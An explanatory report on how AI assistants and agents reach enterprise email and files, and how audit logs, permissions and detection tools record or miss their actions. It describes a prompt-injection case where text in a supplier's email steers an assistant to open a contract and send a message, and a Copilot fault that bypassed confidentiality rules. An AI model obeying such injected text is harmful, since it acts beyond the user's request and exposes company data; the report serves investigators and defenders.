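# Audit Logging and Detection of AI Assistant Access to Enterprise Email and Data

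## How does an AI assistant reach company email and files?

An AI assistant is software built on a language model that searches, reads or writes company data at a person's request. Many companies now give assistants access to staff email and documents, chiefly in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. An assistant that chooses and carries out several steps itself, with or without a person watching, is called an agent. Both can open a confidential contract or send an email in an employee's name within seconds. If the company later needs to find out what happened, its main evidence is the audit log, the service's record of who did what to which item and when.

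For example, an employee named Dana might ask an assistant to find a supplier's emails about a September invoice, compare them with a contract in a shared folder, and send her colleague Priya a summary. The assistant runs one search, reads four messages and one file, and sends one message. Her single instruction leads to seven actions, all on items she has permission to open herself.

### What an audit log holds

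*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft written for NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry describes one event, which is any observable occurrence. NIST was still working through public comments on the draft when it last updated its status page, *Log Management* (2021), in November 2025.

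Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers what an audit record should contain. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the list: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. McLennan Community College's *Content of Audit Records* defines "where" as the software or hardware component and gives a network address as an example of a source.

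An entry for one of the four messages in Dana's mailbox might look like this. The values are invented, and real services use their own field names.

| Part of the entry | Invented value | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Whether other services' clocks agree to the second |
| Actor | Dana's account | Whether Dana herself opened the message |
| Action | Read message | Whether anyone took in the text |
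| Item | "Re: September invoice" | What the message contained |
| Application | The program that made the request | What instruction the program was following |
| Network address | The machine that sent the request | Who was using that machine |
| Outcome | Success | What happened to the text afterwards |

AU-3 does not list the application separately, so it falls under the entities associated with the event. This hardly matters when a person reads mail without an assistant, but it matters a great deal for Dana, because the actor may be her account whether she or the assistant opens the message. The application may be the only part of the entry that differs. AU-3 also does not list the request behind an event, so a service could satisfy it with seven correct entries and no record of what Dana typed.

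Keeping the text of instructions to an assistant creates a privacy risk. NIST warns that audit records can reveal personal information, especially when they record inputs, and these instructions are inputs.

Dana's seven entries may not be in one place either, because the mail, file and sign-in services can each keep their own log. Larger organisations collect such logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which runs detection rules on them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how a SIEM compares incoming entries with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules and filters, and raises an alert when something departs from the pattern. (SOAR is software that automates the response to an alert.) Analysts can also query the collected entries after an incident. A rule might flag an account that opens several hundred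 messages in a minute but correctly ignore Dana's four.

Most of the work is preparation. One log may label a network address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", so someone has to map both to a single term and align the timestamps before the entries can be compared. Someone also has to check that no system is left out. The Australian guidance gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and so cannot see what happens on the other two. Detection rules also need tuning, because loose rules miss real incidents and overly sensitive ones overwhelm analysts with false alarms, which the guidance considers the more common problem. Assistants probably make this tuning harder, since a baseline based on how fast people read email will fit software poorly.

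### Four routes to the same mailbox

Which services get the chance to write an entry depends on the path that the assistant's request takes.

| Route | Machine that sends the request for mail or files | Systems that could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into the office suite | The suite provider's servers | The suite's audit log; the stored conversation |
| Outside service connected through an API | The assistant vendor's servers | The suite's audit log; the sign-in service; the vendor's own logs |
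| Agent with its own identity | The server that hosts the agent | The suite's audit log; the sign-in service; the hosting platform |
| Agent on the employee's computer or in the browser | The employee's computer | The suite's audit log; monitoring software on the computer; the company network |

#### Built into the office suite

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the standard example, and Gemini is its counterpart in Google Workspace. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, a user first types a request in an app such as Word. Copilot then searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to read Microsoft 365 mail, files and chats, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot sends the expanded prompt to a language model and returns the answer to the app. This all happens inside the Microsoft 365 service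 boundary, which also contains the company's tenant, its separate space in the cloud service. Copilot can retrieve only what the user has permission to open.

Microsoft's servers therefore do the searching and reading. Dana's laptop sends a prompt and receives an answer, and it doesn't need to fetch the four messages or the contract. A monitor on the laptop might record the conversation, but it would not record any file access.

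The provider's own records matter most here. Microsoft says in its guidance on compliance tools for Copilot that interactions go into the unified audit log, which its services share. An entry can include references to the files Copilot accessed and any sensitivity labels on them, which are markings such as "confidential" that other controls can act on. Microsoft stores the prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where an investigator with the right role can search for them. So a record of Dana's actual request can exist, which is more than AU-3 requires.

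#### An outside service connected through an API

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector for its assistant Claude uses an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests data from another. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) describes two applications behind the connector. The client application handles functions such as sign-in. The server application publishes tools, such as one that searches SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, or one that reads Teams chats. The two applications communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside tools.

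An undated Anthropic support page, which announces changes for November and December 2026, describes the connection. An administrator first consents to the connector's scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. Dana then signs in with her Microsoft account, and Claude receives an access token, a short-lived credential that works only with the connector. The connector's server exchanges that token for one that Microsoft Graph accepts, a process called the on-behalf-of flow. Neither Dana nor the Claude program she is using ever holds the Graph token. The connector uses delegated permissions, meaning that it acts for Dana and cannot exceed her own access.

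After Dana signs in, every request for her mail comes from Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's own tests, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, treated those requests as coming from Anthropic's network addresses wherever the employee was, so a policy that admits only the company's own network blocks the connector for everyone. Entra also linked each request to the device the employee had used when connecting, rather than the one in use at the time of the request. A record linking Dana's laptop to such a request therefore does not show that the laptop sent it, or even that it was switched on.

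Anthropic says the customer's Microsoft 365 audit log records every Graph call the connector makes, with the time, user, operation and resource. Anthropic also says that it logs sign-ins and tool use itself. Because Microsoft produces the audit log, its documentation is better evidence of what the log records than Anthropic's statement, and a test in the customer's own tenant would be better evidence than either.

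If the company has enabled the connector's writing tools, the email to Priya also carries a header that marks it as agent-initiated. Anthropic does not currently mark file changes, calendar changes or Teams messages, so if Dana had asked for the summary as a Teams message, Priya would have received it without a mark.

#### An agent with its own identity

A company can also give an agent its own account, much as it does for a backup program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID among several new products for this purpose. These products are meant to let a company discover, approve and audit agents through procedures like those it uses for staff. South expects most enterprises to start with an enhanced service account, which is an ordinary program's identity with added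 details such as the agent's model, provider and version.

Suppose Dana sends her request to such an agent, run by her finance department. The server that hosts the agent, which may belong to the company or a supplier, makes the calls. The sign-in service could record the credential it issues to the agent, the mail and file services could record the seven actions, and the hosting platform could keep a trace of the steps in between.

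The log entries may now name the agent as the actor, which identifies what made the request but not necessarily whom it was for. If the agent holds application permissions, which belong to the application and need no signed-in user, the mail service may receive no information that Dana was involved. Forty other people might use the same agent that morning. South also points out that an agent can alternate between working independently and acting on behalf of a user, so the same account name may refer to independent work in one entry and a user's request in the next.

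#### An agent on the employee's computer or in the browser

One way for software on Dana's own machine to reach her mail is to call the API directly. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* describes a local and a remote connector for companies that run the Claude desktop app with a model hosted by another provider. With the remote connector, Anthropic's infrastructure calls Microsoft Graph, so the laptop needs no network path to it. With the local connector, a process on the laptop stores the tokens and calls Graph itself.

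Dana would notice little difference with a local connector. In the logs, however, requests would come from her computer instead of Anthropic's network, and Anthropic's connector service would no longer be a possible source of records. The company would need endpoint telemetry, which records processes, files and network connections on an employee's computer. It could still identify the local connector by its own application registration in the company's tenant, which the connector uses to sign in.

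A browser agent provides no such marker. It clicks and types in a browser where Dana has already signed in, so it uses her existing session and needs no separate consent or token of its own. The mail service receives the same kind of page request as it would from Dana. South writes that these agents bypass the authorisation controls built around APIs, and that telling their actions from the user's is "nearly impossible". That judgement is most persuasive from the mail service's side, since telemetry on the laptop could still show that an agent was running at 09:14. The telemetry would not prove that the agent opened the message, because Dana might have been reading her mail at the same moment.

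### Three questions for an investigator

Suppose the terms of the supplier's contract turn up at a competitor a week later, and an investigator goes to the logs.

A complete record of what was accessed lists the search, the four messages, the contract and the email to Priya. A partial record, such as one with the contract but only three of the messages, is easy to mistake for a complete one.

An action on company email or files may have been taken by an employee, an assistant working through her account, an agent with its own account, or an intruder who has her password. In an October 2025 paper, South says that services often log an agent's API call "indistinguishably" from the user's own action, but gives no count of how often. Anthropic's description of its connector suggests at least two possible clues, the sender's network address and the header on outgoing mail, though each helps only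 if a log records it.

The log may not show at whose request the assistant acted. A click on "Send" is fairly good evidence of what a person wanted, but an assistant has to work out from loose instructions what to open and whom to write to. It may also act without checking back. Anthropic says that in the connector's "Automatically approve" mode, an email can go out without the user's confirmation unless an automated check flags it as risky or the company requires approval. One of the supplier's four emails might also contain a prompt injection, text that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. If that text told it to open the contract and write to Priya, the log entries could match those from an honest request by Dana. The investigator would need the conversation itself, if anyone had kept it, to tell the two apart.

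## Whose permissions does the assistant use?

Most assistants that employees connect to company email use delegated permissions, which let the assistant use the employee's access. When an employee asks for a supplier's emails, the mail service checks both what the employee may open and what the company has allowed the assistant to do on the employee's behalf. An agent that works overnight might instead have application permissions, which can cover every mailbox in the company. An investigator needs to know which type of permission the assistant had, because it limits what the assistant could have read.

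### From consent to the first email

Delegated access to Dana's mail takes four steps.

1. **Consent.** Dana or an administrator approves the scopes that the assistant requests, such as Mail.Read for reading mail. Microsoft keeps a record of the approval, called an OAuth2PermissionGrant.
2. **Token.** Dana signs in, and Entra issues an access token that identifies her, the application and the approved scopes.
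3. **Call.** The assistant sends the token to Microsoft Graph with its request, for example for messages that mention the September invoice.
4. **Check.** The service tests whether the scopes allow this type of request and whether Dana herself may open the items.

With application permissions, none of the four steps involves Dana. An administrator normally has to consent, and the application signs in with its own secret or certificate. The token doesn't identify a user, so the service can check only what the application is allowed to do.

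The same scope name can exist as both a delegated and an application permission. As a delegated permission, Files.Read.All lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open. Microsoft explains that as an application permission, it lets the application read any file in the tenant. An administrator reviewing an assistant therefore has to check each permission's type as well as its name.

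Application permissions can give an attacker a lot of power. *Cloud forensics* (ShivaP, 2024), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes an intruder who took over an application that could change administrative roles. The intruder used it to make another compromised account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant.

### The intersection rule

For delegated permissions, the assistant's access is the overlap of two sets:

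effective access = scopes granted to the application ∩ rights of the user

Suppose that Dana's company has approved only Mail.Read and Files.Read.All for her assistant.

| What the assistant tries to do | Within the scopes? | Within Dana's rights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's four emails | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open the contract in the shared folder | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
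| Open a payroll file closed to Dana | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Send Priya the summary | No, this needs Mail.Send | Yes | Blocked |

An administrator can have far broader rights than Dana, so the same scopes can give the assistant more access. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of User.ReadWrite.All, a scope for editing user profiles. An application with this delegated permission can edit everyone's profile if the signed-in user is an application administrator, but only the user's own profile if they have no administrative role.

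ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a post on a security blog, applies the rule to Anthropic's connector. For email, it finds that an administrative role makes little difference. An Exchange Administrator manages the company's mailboxes, but the role doesn't include reading their contents. Claude could therefore read only the administrator's own mailbox and any others to which someone had explicitly given that administrator access.

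According to the blog, the difference should be much larger for files. The blog says that if a SharePoint or Global Administrator connects Claude, it can search files across nearly the whole tenant, including colleagues' personal storage. For Teams, the blog describes wider access to standard channels as likely but unproven, and says that private channels stay closed to administrators who are not members.

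The claim about files needs testing before anyone relies on it. ad-cloud-sec accepts that administrators do not belong to every site by default, but argues that SharePoint lets them in anyway through an administrative override, which also works for requests from Claude. The post includes no test results to support this, and an administrator who can grant himself access to a site does not necessarily have it already. A company could test the claim by connecting a test administrator account and searching for a unique phrase stored in a site that the account has never joined.

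ad-cloud-sec reported the issue to Anthropic on 8 April 2026. By its paraphrase, Anthropic replied that such accounts already have access to other people's data under Microsoft's permission model, and the connector merely reflects it. The blog agrees that the connector works as designed. It objects to an unqualified promise in Anthropic's security guide that users cannot access other users' private files or emails, and it recommends restricting the connector to ordinary accounts.

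### Domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace

Domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace combines features of both kinds of permission. A super administrator approves an application and a list of scopes for the whole organisation. To read Dana's mail, the application's service account signs a request that names Dana, and Google returns an access token for her data, limited to the approved scopes. Dana doesn't sign in or approve anything, and the service account can get a token for another user, such as Priya, in the same way.

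The intersection rule still applies to each token, but the application chooses the user. Its total reach is therefore the approved scopes combined with everything that any of those users may open:

total reach = approved scopes ∩ (Dana's rights ∪ Priya's rights ∪ everyone else's)

In a company of 500 people, a mail-reading scope approved in this way covers all 500 mailboxes. This is close to the access a Microsoft application permission would give, even though each request runs in one person's name. Anyone who steals the service account's key can read the same mailboxes.

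### Access that outlasts the sign-in

In the on-behalf-of flow, the connector's server exchanges Dana's token for one that Microsoft Graph accepts. Entra checks both Dana's token and the server's own credentials before issuing the new token. Microsoft allows only delegated scopes in this exchange, so the server can't use it to gain more access than Dana has.

The server also can't show Dana a consent screen in the middle of a request, so someone has to approve its access to Graph beforehand. If the company requires an extra check, such as a code from Dana's phone, the exchange fails until she completes it.

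An access token lasts for about an hour. To keep its access after that, an application can request the offline_access scope, which lets it receive a refresh token. It exchanges the refresh token for new access tokens without asking Dana to sign in again. By default, most Microsoft refresh tokens last 90 days, but those for single-page web applications last 24 hours. Each use also produces a new refresh token, so an assistant in regular use can keep its access for many months unless a company policy forces a new sign-in.

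An investigator should therefore read "signed-in user" as someone who signed in at some point, not necessarily someone who was present when the request was made. If an assistant reads Dana's mail at 3 a.m. with delegated permissions, she may have been asleep.

Changing Dana's password may not stop the assistant either. Microsoft treats an application that can keep a secret, such as one running on a server, as a confidential client. According to Microsoft's table of revocation events, a confidential client keeps its refresh tokens when a user changes her own password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal. It loses them if an administrator resets the password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre. Revoking all of Dana's refresh tokens directly is safer, but an access token that the assistant already holds may still work until it expires.

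The offline_access scope does not open a mailbox on its own, although Petri's *The Agents Entra Can't See* calls it the most dangerous scope for AI that users can approve themselves. The concern about lasting access is reasonable, but Microsoft says that any delegated permission implicitly brings offline_access with it. An administrator therefore learns little from seeing it, and the other scopes on the list matter more.

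### What employees can approve on their own

Microsoft has taken many of these decisions away from employees. In mid-August 2025, its default settings began blocking users from approving four broad file and site permissions. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* reports that a second group, covering mail, calendars, chats and meetings, was due to follow by late November.

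By May 2026, Microsoft's policy page listed 28 Graph permissions that users could not approve on their own, half of them read-only. The list includes Mail.Read, Calendars.Read, Chat.Read, Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All. Microsoft (2026) announced eight more for contacts, people and tasks, with rollout planned for June and early July. These rules apply to tenants that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new tenants. A tenant with its own policy may be stricter or looser.

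Users can still approve certain mail permissions for six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. Mail.Send is not on the May list or among the eight additions, so under the published rules Dana may be able to let an outside application send email as her, even though she cannot let it read her inbox.

Another Microsoft page still gives mailbox access as an example of what users can approve by default. The policy page is more specific and fits the later notice, so the example is probably out of date. An administrator can check the tenant's setting to see what its users can approve. Consents granted before the 2026 change remain in force, so they need a separate check.

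Under these defaults, Dana could not connect Claude without an administrator's approval. Anthropic lists eight default permissions for Claude's access to Microsoft 365, and all eight are on Microsoft's blocked list. A Global Administrator has to approve the connector once for the tenant, after which employees can connect without approving the permissions themselves. For the remote connector, Anthropic says the consent screen includes write permissions such as Mail.Send and Files.ReadWrite.All, and that accepting it approves all the listed permissions for every user. The company can then limit which employees may sign in to the connector.

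Consent rules do not cover every way an agent can gain access. If Dana gives an agent her username and password, the agent can sign in through one of Microsoft's built-in applications. Petri points out that this creates no consent record and appears in Entra as a normal user sign-in.

### Access that nobody was using

Under delegated permissions, an assistant sees only what the user may see, as vendors often say, but that may be more than the user realizes. An employee might still have access to the files of a project she left four years ago, or to a site that someone once shared with the whole company. She may never have opened either, and may not know that they exist.

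ad-cloud-sec argues that this unused access did little harm while finding the files took effort. An assistant that searches the whole tenant removes most of that effort. Dana could ask about a supplier's prices and receive an answer drawn from an old acquisition folder. The blog makes the same point about administrators, who previously had to open special tools to read a colleague's files and could now do it with a casual question. It gives no figures for how often either happens, so its argument shows a plausible risk and does not establish the size of the problem.

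A single token can also give access to several kinds of data. In another post on the connector, ad-cloud-sec notes that one prompt can draw on email, chats, documents, calendars and meeting transcripts together. Even if each item is harmless alone, the combined answer can reveal something that no single item contains.

The permission check also ignores the purpose of a request. Dana's task needs four messages and one contract, while her effective access may include thousands of items. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish holding a valid token from having authority for a particular action, and therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. If instructions injected through a supplier's email cause the assistant to request the acquisition folder, the service allows the request because the token is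 valid and Dana has access. Surapani and colleagues propose checking authority at every tool call but, after reviewing 89 sources, list this kind of enforcement among the main unresolved gaps.

Companies can reduce the excess by removing old permissions before they introduce an assistant. Microsoft also offers two ways to keep sites out of search. Restricted SharePoint Search limits results to an approved list of up to 100 sites, and Restricted Content Discovery hides individual sites. Microsoft designed both for Copilot, and ad-cloud-sec advises companies to test whether they also work for Claude.

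### Labels and data-loss prevention as a second barrier

A company may want to keep an assistant from using some items that the employee is allowed to open. It can give these items a sensitivity label and write a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule, which restricts what people or software can do with sensitive content. One such rule keeps Copilot from using any email, Office document or PDF labeled "Confidential".

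Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how this should work. It describes sending a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule protected the text, but the answer revealed that a message existed.

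This barrier relies on a label-based rule, so it does not protect unlabelled files. It also depends on Copilot applying the rule correctly, because the employee still has permission to open the item.

#### The Copilot Chat fault of early 2026

In January and February 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that such rules should have excluded. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. In its advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected.

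Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of first logging the problem, according to The Stack, but the rollout took weeks. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout in some environments. It later said it had deployed an update worldwide for enterprise customers.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* also quotes Microsoft's reply that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because users had written the affected messages themselves and could already open them. However, it does not address the concern of a company that used the rule to keep those messages out of Copilot altogether. If Dana had drafted a confidential email to the company's lawyers, Copilot could have included its contents in a summary, which she might then have passed to Priya without noticing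 where the contents came from.

Office 365 for IT Pros notes that Sent Items seems an easy folder to test, since confidential messages routinely end up there. A company can run the Project Bunny test itself by putting a labelled message in each mail folder, and can repeat it after Microsoft changes Copilot.

It is unclear whether affected customers could identify these events in their own logs. Microsoft's statement, which The Stack printed in full, includes no method for finding the affected conversations. TechInformed reports that public copies of the incident notice omit the number of tenants affected and the number of emails processed.

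A customer could look for stored Copilot answers that used labelled emails from the two folders, but only if it still had the conversations and could trace each answer to its source messages. The fault's starting date is also uncertain. Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January, but Office 365 for IT Pros gives that as the day customers first reported it, so a search that begins there could miss earlier cases.

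## What does Microsoft 365 record when its own Copilot is used?

A customer trying to find conversations affected by the Copilot Chat fault would start with the CopilotInteraction record. Microsoft 365 writes this record to the unified audit log when someone uses one of Microsoft's Copilots, with no extra setup if the company has auditing turned on. The record includes the user, the time, the app and the items Copilot opened, but not the prompt, the answer or the identity of the user's device.

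The CopilotInteraction record may also be the only trace of what Copilot read. When Copilot opens a file to answer a question, Microsoft 365 probably logs this record but no ordinary file-access event, so a detection rule based only on ordinary events would miss the access.

### A record of Dana's request

Suppose Dana types her request about the September invoice into Copilot Chat. The record below is made up and shortened. Its field names come from Microsoft's list of audit fields, as of February 2026, and from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, which contains a formal schema and two sample records.

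```
CreationTime:  2026-10-05T09:14:07
Operation:     CopilotInteraction
UserId:        dana@example.com
ClientIP:      203.0.113.24
AppIdentity:   Copilot.MicrosoftCopilot.BizChat
AppHost:       BizChat
AgentId:       (none)
Contexts:      (none)
ThreadId:      19:example-thread
Messages:
  ID: 1791191641210   isPrompt: true   JailbreakDetected: false
  ID: 1791191646870   isPrompt: false
ModelTransparencyDetails:
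  ModelProviderName: ExampleProvider   ModelName: example-model
AccessedResources:
  ID: message-1   Type: email   Action: Read   Status: Success
    SensitivityLabelId: (none)    XPIADetected: false
  (three more emails)
  ID: file-1   Name: Supplier contract.docx   Type: docx
    Action: Read   Status: Success   PolicyDetails: (none)
    SensitivityLabelId: label-17   XPIADetected: false
```

Neither of Microsoft's samples includes an email, so the email entries described here are based on the written definitions and may look different in a real log. The formal schema also lacks some fields from the newer list, including AgentId, Status and XPIADetected. A company should check a record from its own tenant before it builds a search on these entries or fields.

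The constructed record does not cover the email to Priya. Microsoft lists read, create and modify as common actions but does not explain how it would record a sent message, so an investigator should also look for that message in the mail logs.

### User, time and app

The UserId field identifies the person Copilot worked for. In *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Security and Governance AMA* (Gilbert, 2024), an online question session, a Microsoft employee confirmed that the log attributes the items Copilot opens to the user. That user may not have entered the prompt, however. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Audit log activities* defines the event as a user, or an administrator or system on the user's behalf, entering prompts. Copilot Cowork, a newer feature for long, multi-step tasks, can also run prompts on a schedule.

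Both of Microsoft's samples include ClientIP, which may help locate the user. In one sample, however, the address is in a range reserved for private networks, so it would mean little to anyone outside that network.

Each prompt normally produces one record. If Dana asks a question and two follow-ups, the log gains three records (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Using Audit Events to Determine Level of Copilot Activity*, 2024), and their shared ThreadId shows that they belong to one conversation. Audit searches can return the same record more than once, so an investigator has to remove duplicates before counting. Microsoft also warns that a single action can trigger several events for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how many requests someone made.

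AppHost shows where the user worked with Copilot. BizChat means the Copilot Chat client, and Word means Copilot inside a Word document. Outlook has three values: Outlook, OutlookSidepane for the panel beside the mail, and OutlookOnCanvas for help inside a draft. An exact-match search for "Outlook" would miss the other two.

The AppIdentity field identifies the Copilot or AI application. According to Microsoft, an administrator who needs a specific value has to export the Copilot records and filter them outside Purview, its audit and compliance portal.

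If Dana had used an agent, the record would include its AgentName, AgentVersion and AgentId, which identifies the agent and could indicate its type. Copilot Studio separately logs changes to agents in events such as BotComponentUpdate. An investigator can use those events to check whether someone altered the agent shortly before Dana used it.

The ModelTransparencyDetails field can contain the language model's name, version and provider. One of Microsoft's two samples has only a name, "DEEP_LEO", and the other has none of these. The AISystemPlugin field lists extensions. If it contains BingWebSearch, Copilot used the public web for that request.

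### The items Copilot opened

A file can appear in two fields, so an investigator needs to search both. The Contexts field describes what the user was working in, and AccessedResources lists what Copilot accessed to answer. In one Microsoft sample, a user works with Copilot in the Word document AboutElephants.docx, which appears in Contexts, while AccessedResources is empty. If Dana had opened the supplier's contract in Word and asked Copilot to summarise it, a search of AccessedResources alone might miss the file.

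Each entry in AccessedResources has several parts.

| Part | What it contains | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ID, Name, SiteUrl | The item and its location | Which email or file Copilot accessed |
| Action | Read, create or modify, among others | Whether Copilot only read the item or also changed it |
| Status | Success or failure | Whether the attempt worked |
| SensitivityLabelId | The label's identifier | How sensitive the item was, after looking up the label's name |
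| PolicyDetails | The policy that blocked or restricted access | Whether a rule intervened, and which one |
| XPIADetected | Whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the item | Which item to inspect first |

XPIA stands for cross prompt injection attack. A "true" value points to a suspicious email or file but does not show that Copilot followed its instructions. A "false" value means only that Microsoft's detector found nothing. A similar flag in Messages, JailbreakDetected, marks an attempt in the user's own prompt to get around Copilot's safeguards. The difference helps identify who wanted an action, since the XPIA flag points towards the author of the email or file and JailbreakDetected points towards the user.

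The list doesn't show how much of an item Copilot read or whether any of it reached the answer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it. The audit record still listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The article also reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that the opposing side in a lawsuit could demand every file on such a list, even one that Copilot opened only briefly.

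A customer could also use these fields to look for the Copilot Chat fault, by searching for records in which Copilot successfully read a confidential email and PolicyDetails is empty. This would work only if Copilot logged the labels correctly while failing to apply the rule.

### Where the prompts and answers are

The Messages field contains an identifier for each prompt and response but none of the text. Microsoft confirms this in its detailed list of limitations, which states, as of April 2026, that the audit data does not include the actual prompt or response. Microsoft's overview of compliance tools for Copilot can mislead on this point because it says that the unified audit log captures prompts and responses.

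The text is stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's security blog by davidrobbins (2026), explains how to retrieve it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for finding and exporting evidence. Each message has a class that depends on the app. For Dana's request, the class would be IPM.SkypeTeams.Message.Copilot.BizChat, and an investigator can search her mailbox for that class or for all Copilot activity.

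A keyword search can miss part of a conversation because it returns only the messages that contain the word. A search for "invoice", for example, might find Dana's prompt but not Copilot's answer. One premium option adds the rest of the conversation from 12 hours before and after each match, and another collects the files mentioned in the conversation. A search for Copilot activity does not return Copilot's "memories", the facts it saves about a user for later, because Microsoft stores them as contact entries.

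An investigator can also read prompts and responses in activity explorer, part of Purview's Data Security Posture Management tool. This requires membership in the Content Explorer Content Viewer role group, so permission to search the audit log may not be enough.

A third route, the aiInteractionHistory interface in Microsoft Graph, lets a program retrieve the interactions. Some administrators previously used scripts that read the hidden folder directly. When Office 365 for IT Pros tried this in August 2025, the preview text of some answers was blank, although the raw record contained the answers in Base64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary characters. Anyone relying on a script that read only the preview could have wrongly concluded that Copilot had not replied. Microsoft has since blocked Graph access to such hidden folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks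 Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, which recommends aiInteractionHistory as the replacement.

### Devices and Teams meetings

As of April 2026, Microsoft did not include device identity in Copilot's audit details. Dana's record therefore can't show whether she used her work laptop, her phone or a computer at home. An investigator can look for a sign-in at about the same time. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* examines a sign-in by a Copilot client and finds that it came from an unmanaged device. Matching a sign-in to the Copilot record by user and time is reasonable, but the match becomes uncertain if Dana was signed in on several devices.

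Microsoft does not support auditing, eDiscovery or retention for Copilot in Teams meetings that have transcripts turned off. If Dana asked Copilot during such a meeting what price the supplier had offered, the company might later find neither an audit record nor the text of the exchange.

On the same page, Microsoft warns that even with transcripts on, auditing does not capture Copilot's references to them. Yet in a 2024 notice, *MC720180*, Microsoft announced that AccessedResources would contain a link to the meeting recording. These statements could both be true if the log identifies the recording but not the use of its transcript. A company that relies on these records should hold a test meeting to see what the log records.

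### Three record types for AI applications

CopilotInteraction is one of three main record types for people's use of AI applications. Microsoft distinguishes them by who made the application and whether the company has deployed it.

| Record type | What it covers | Form of AppIdentity |
|---|---|---|
| CopilotInteraction | Copilots developed by Microsoft | Copilot.MicrosoftCopilot.BizChat |
| ConnectedAIAppInteraction | Custom-built Copilots and outside AI applications that the company has deployed and registered | ConnectedAIApp.Entra.[application ID] |
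| AIAppInteraction | Outside AI applications that the company has not deployed | AIApp.SaaS.[application name] |

If Dana pasted the contract into a public chatbot, any record would be an AIAppInteraction. Microsoft produces these records only if data-loss-prevention monitoring is in place for the browser or network. Records for non-Microsoft applications also require separate billing.

Microsoft's definition puts custom-built Copilots under ConnectedAIAppInteraction, but its examples put an application built in Copilot Studio under CopilotInteraction. Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation, as of May 2026, also uses CopilotInteraction. A search for a custom agent's records should therefore include both types.

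It is also unclear which definition covers Anthropic's connector for Claude. A company approves and registers the connector, which seems to fit the second definition, but Microsoft does not name it as an example. The absence of ConnectedAIAppInteraction records therefore doesn't prove that Claude read nothing.

Microsoft's training material from December 2025 also lists more specialised types, including TeamCopilotInteraction, for features such as automatic meeting notes, and CopilotResponseExported, for when a user copies or exports Copilot's output. In the case of the leaked contract terms, the second type might show that Dana took a summary out of Copilot.

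Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether administrative changes to Copilot are audited. In its April 2026 list of limitations, Microsoft states that it does not yet support auditing these changes, but its field list from February includes operations for them, such as UpdateTenantSettings and CreatePlugin. The named operations are stronger evidence that at least some changes are logged. An administrator can check by changing a harmless setting and searching the log for the change.

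### How coverage grew

In April 2024, Office 365 for IT Pros found no audit events when people used Copilot in Outlook to draft messages or summarise threads, although Microsoft's usage reports counted that activity. Microsoft's current field list includes the three Outlook values of AppHost, so the 2024 finding no longer applies to Outlook as a whole, though some Outlook features may still write no record.

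Microsoft also added data to AccessedResources gradually. The field was empty for Copilot in meetings until March 2024, when Microsoft began adding links to recordings. By late May, *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) reported similar progress for video transcripts in Stream, Microsoft's video service. An empty list in an old record is therefore weak evidence that Copilot opened nothing. The same applies to some file reads before August 2025, when Microsoft fixed a fault that left out file names.

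Microsoft had documented the three record types by March 2025. More recent additions cover work that continues after the user has typed a request. In June 2026, Microsoft listed typical audit events for Copilot Cowork, including running a scheduled prompt, starting a browser task and creating a file in the user's OneDrive. The full conversation and the text of scheduled prompts are available through eDiscovery.

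### Copilot reads and ordinary access events

When Dana opens a file herself, SharePoint normally logs a FileAccessed event. The corresponding Exchange event for email is MailItemsAccessed. Many existing detection rules rely on these events, so they could miss Copilot's reading if it doesn't produce them too.

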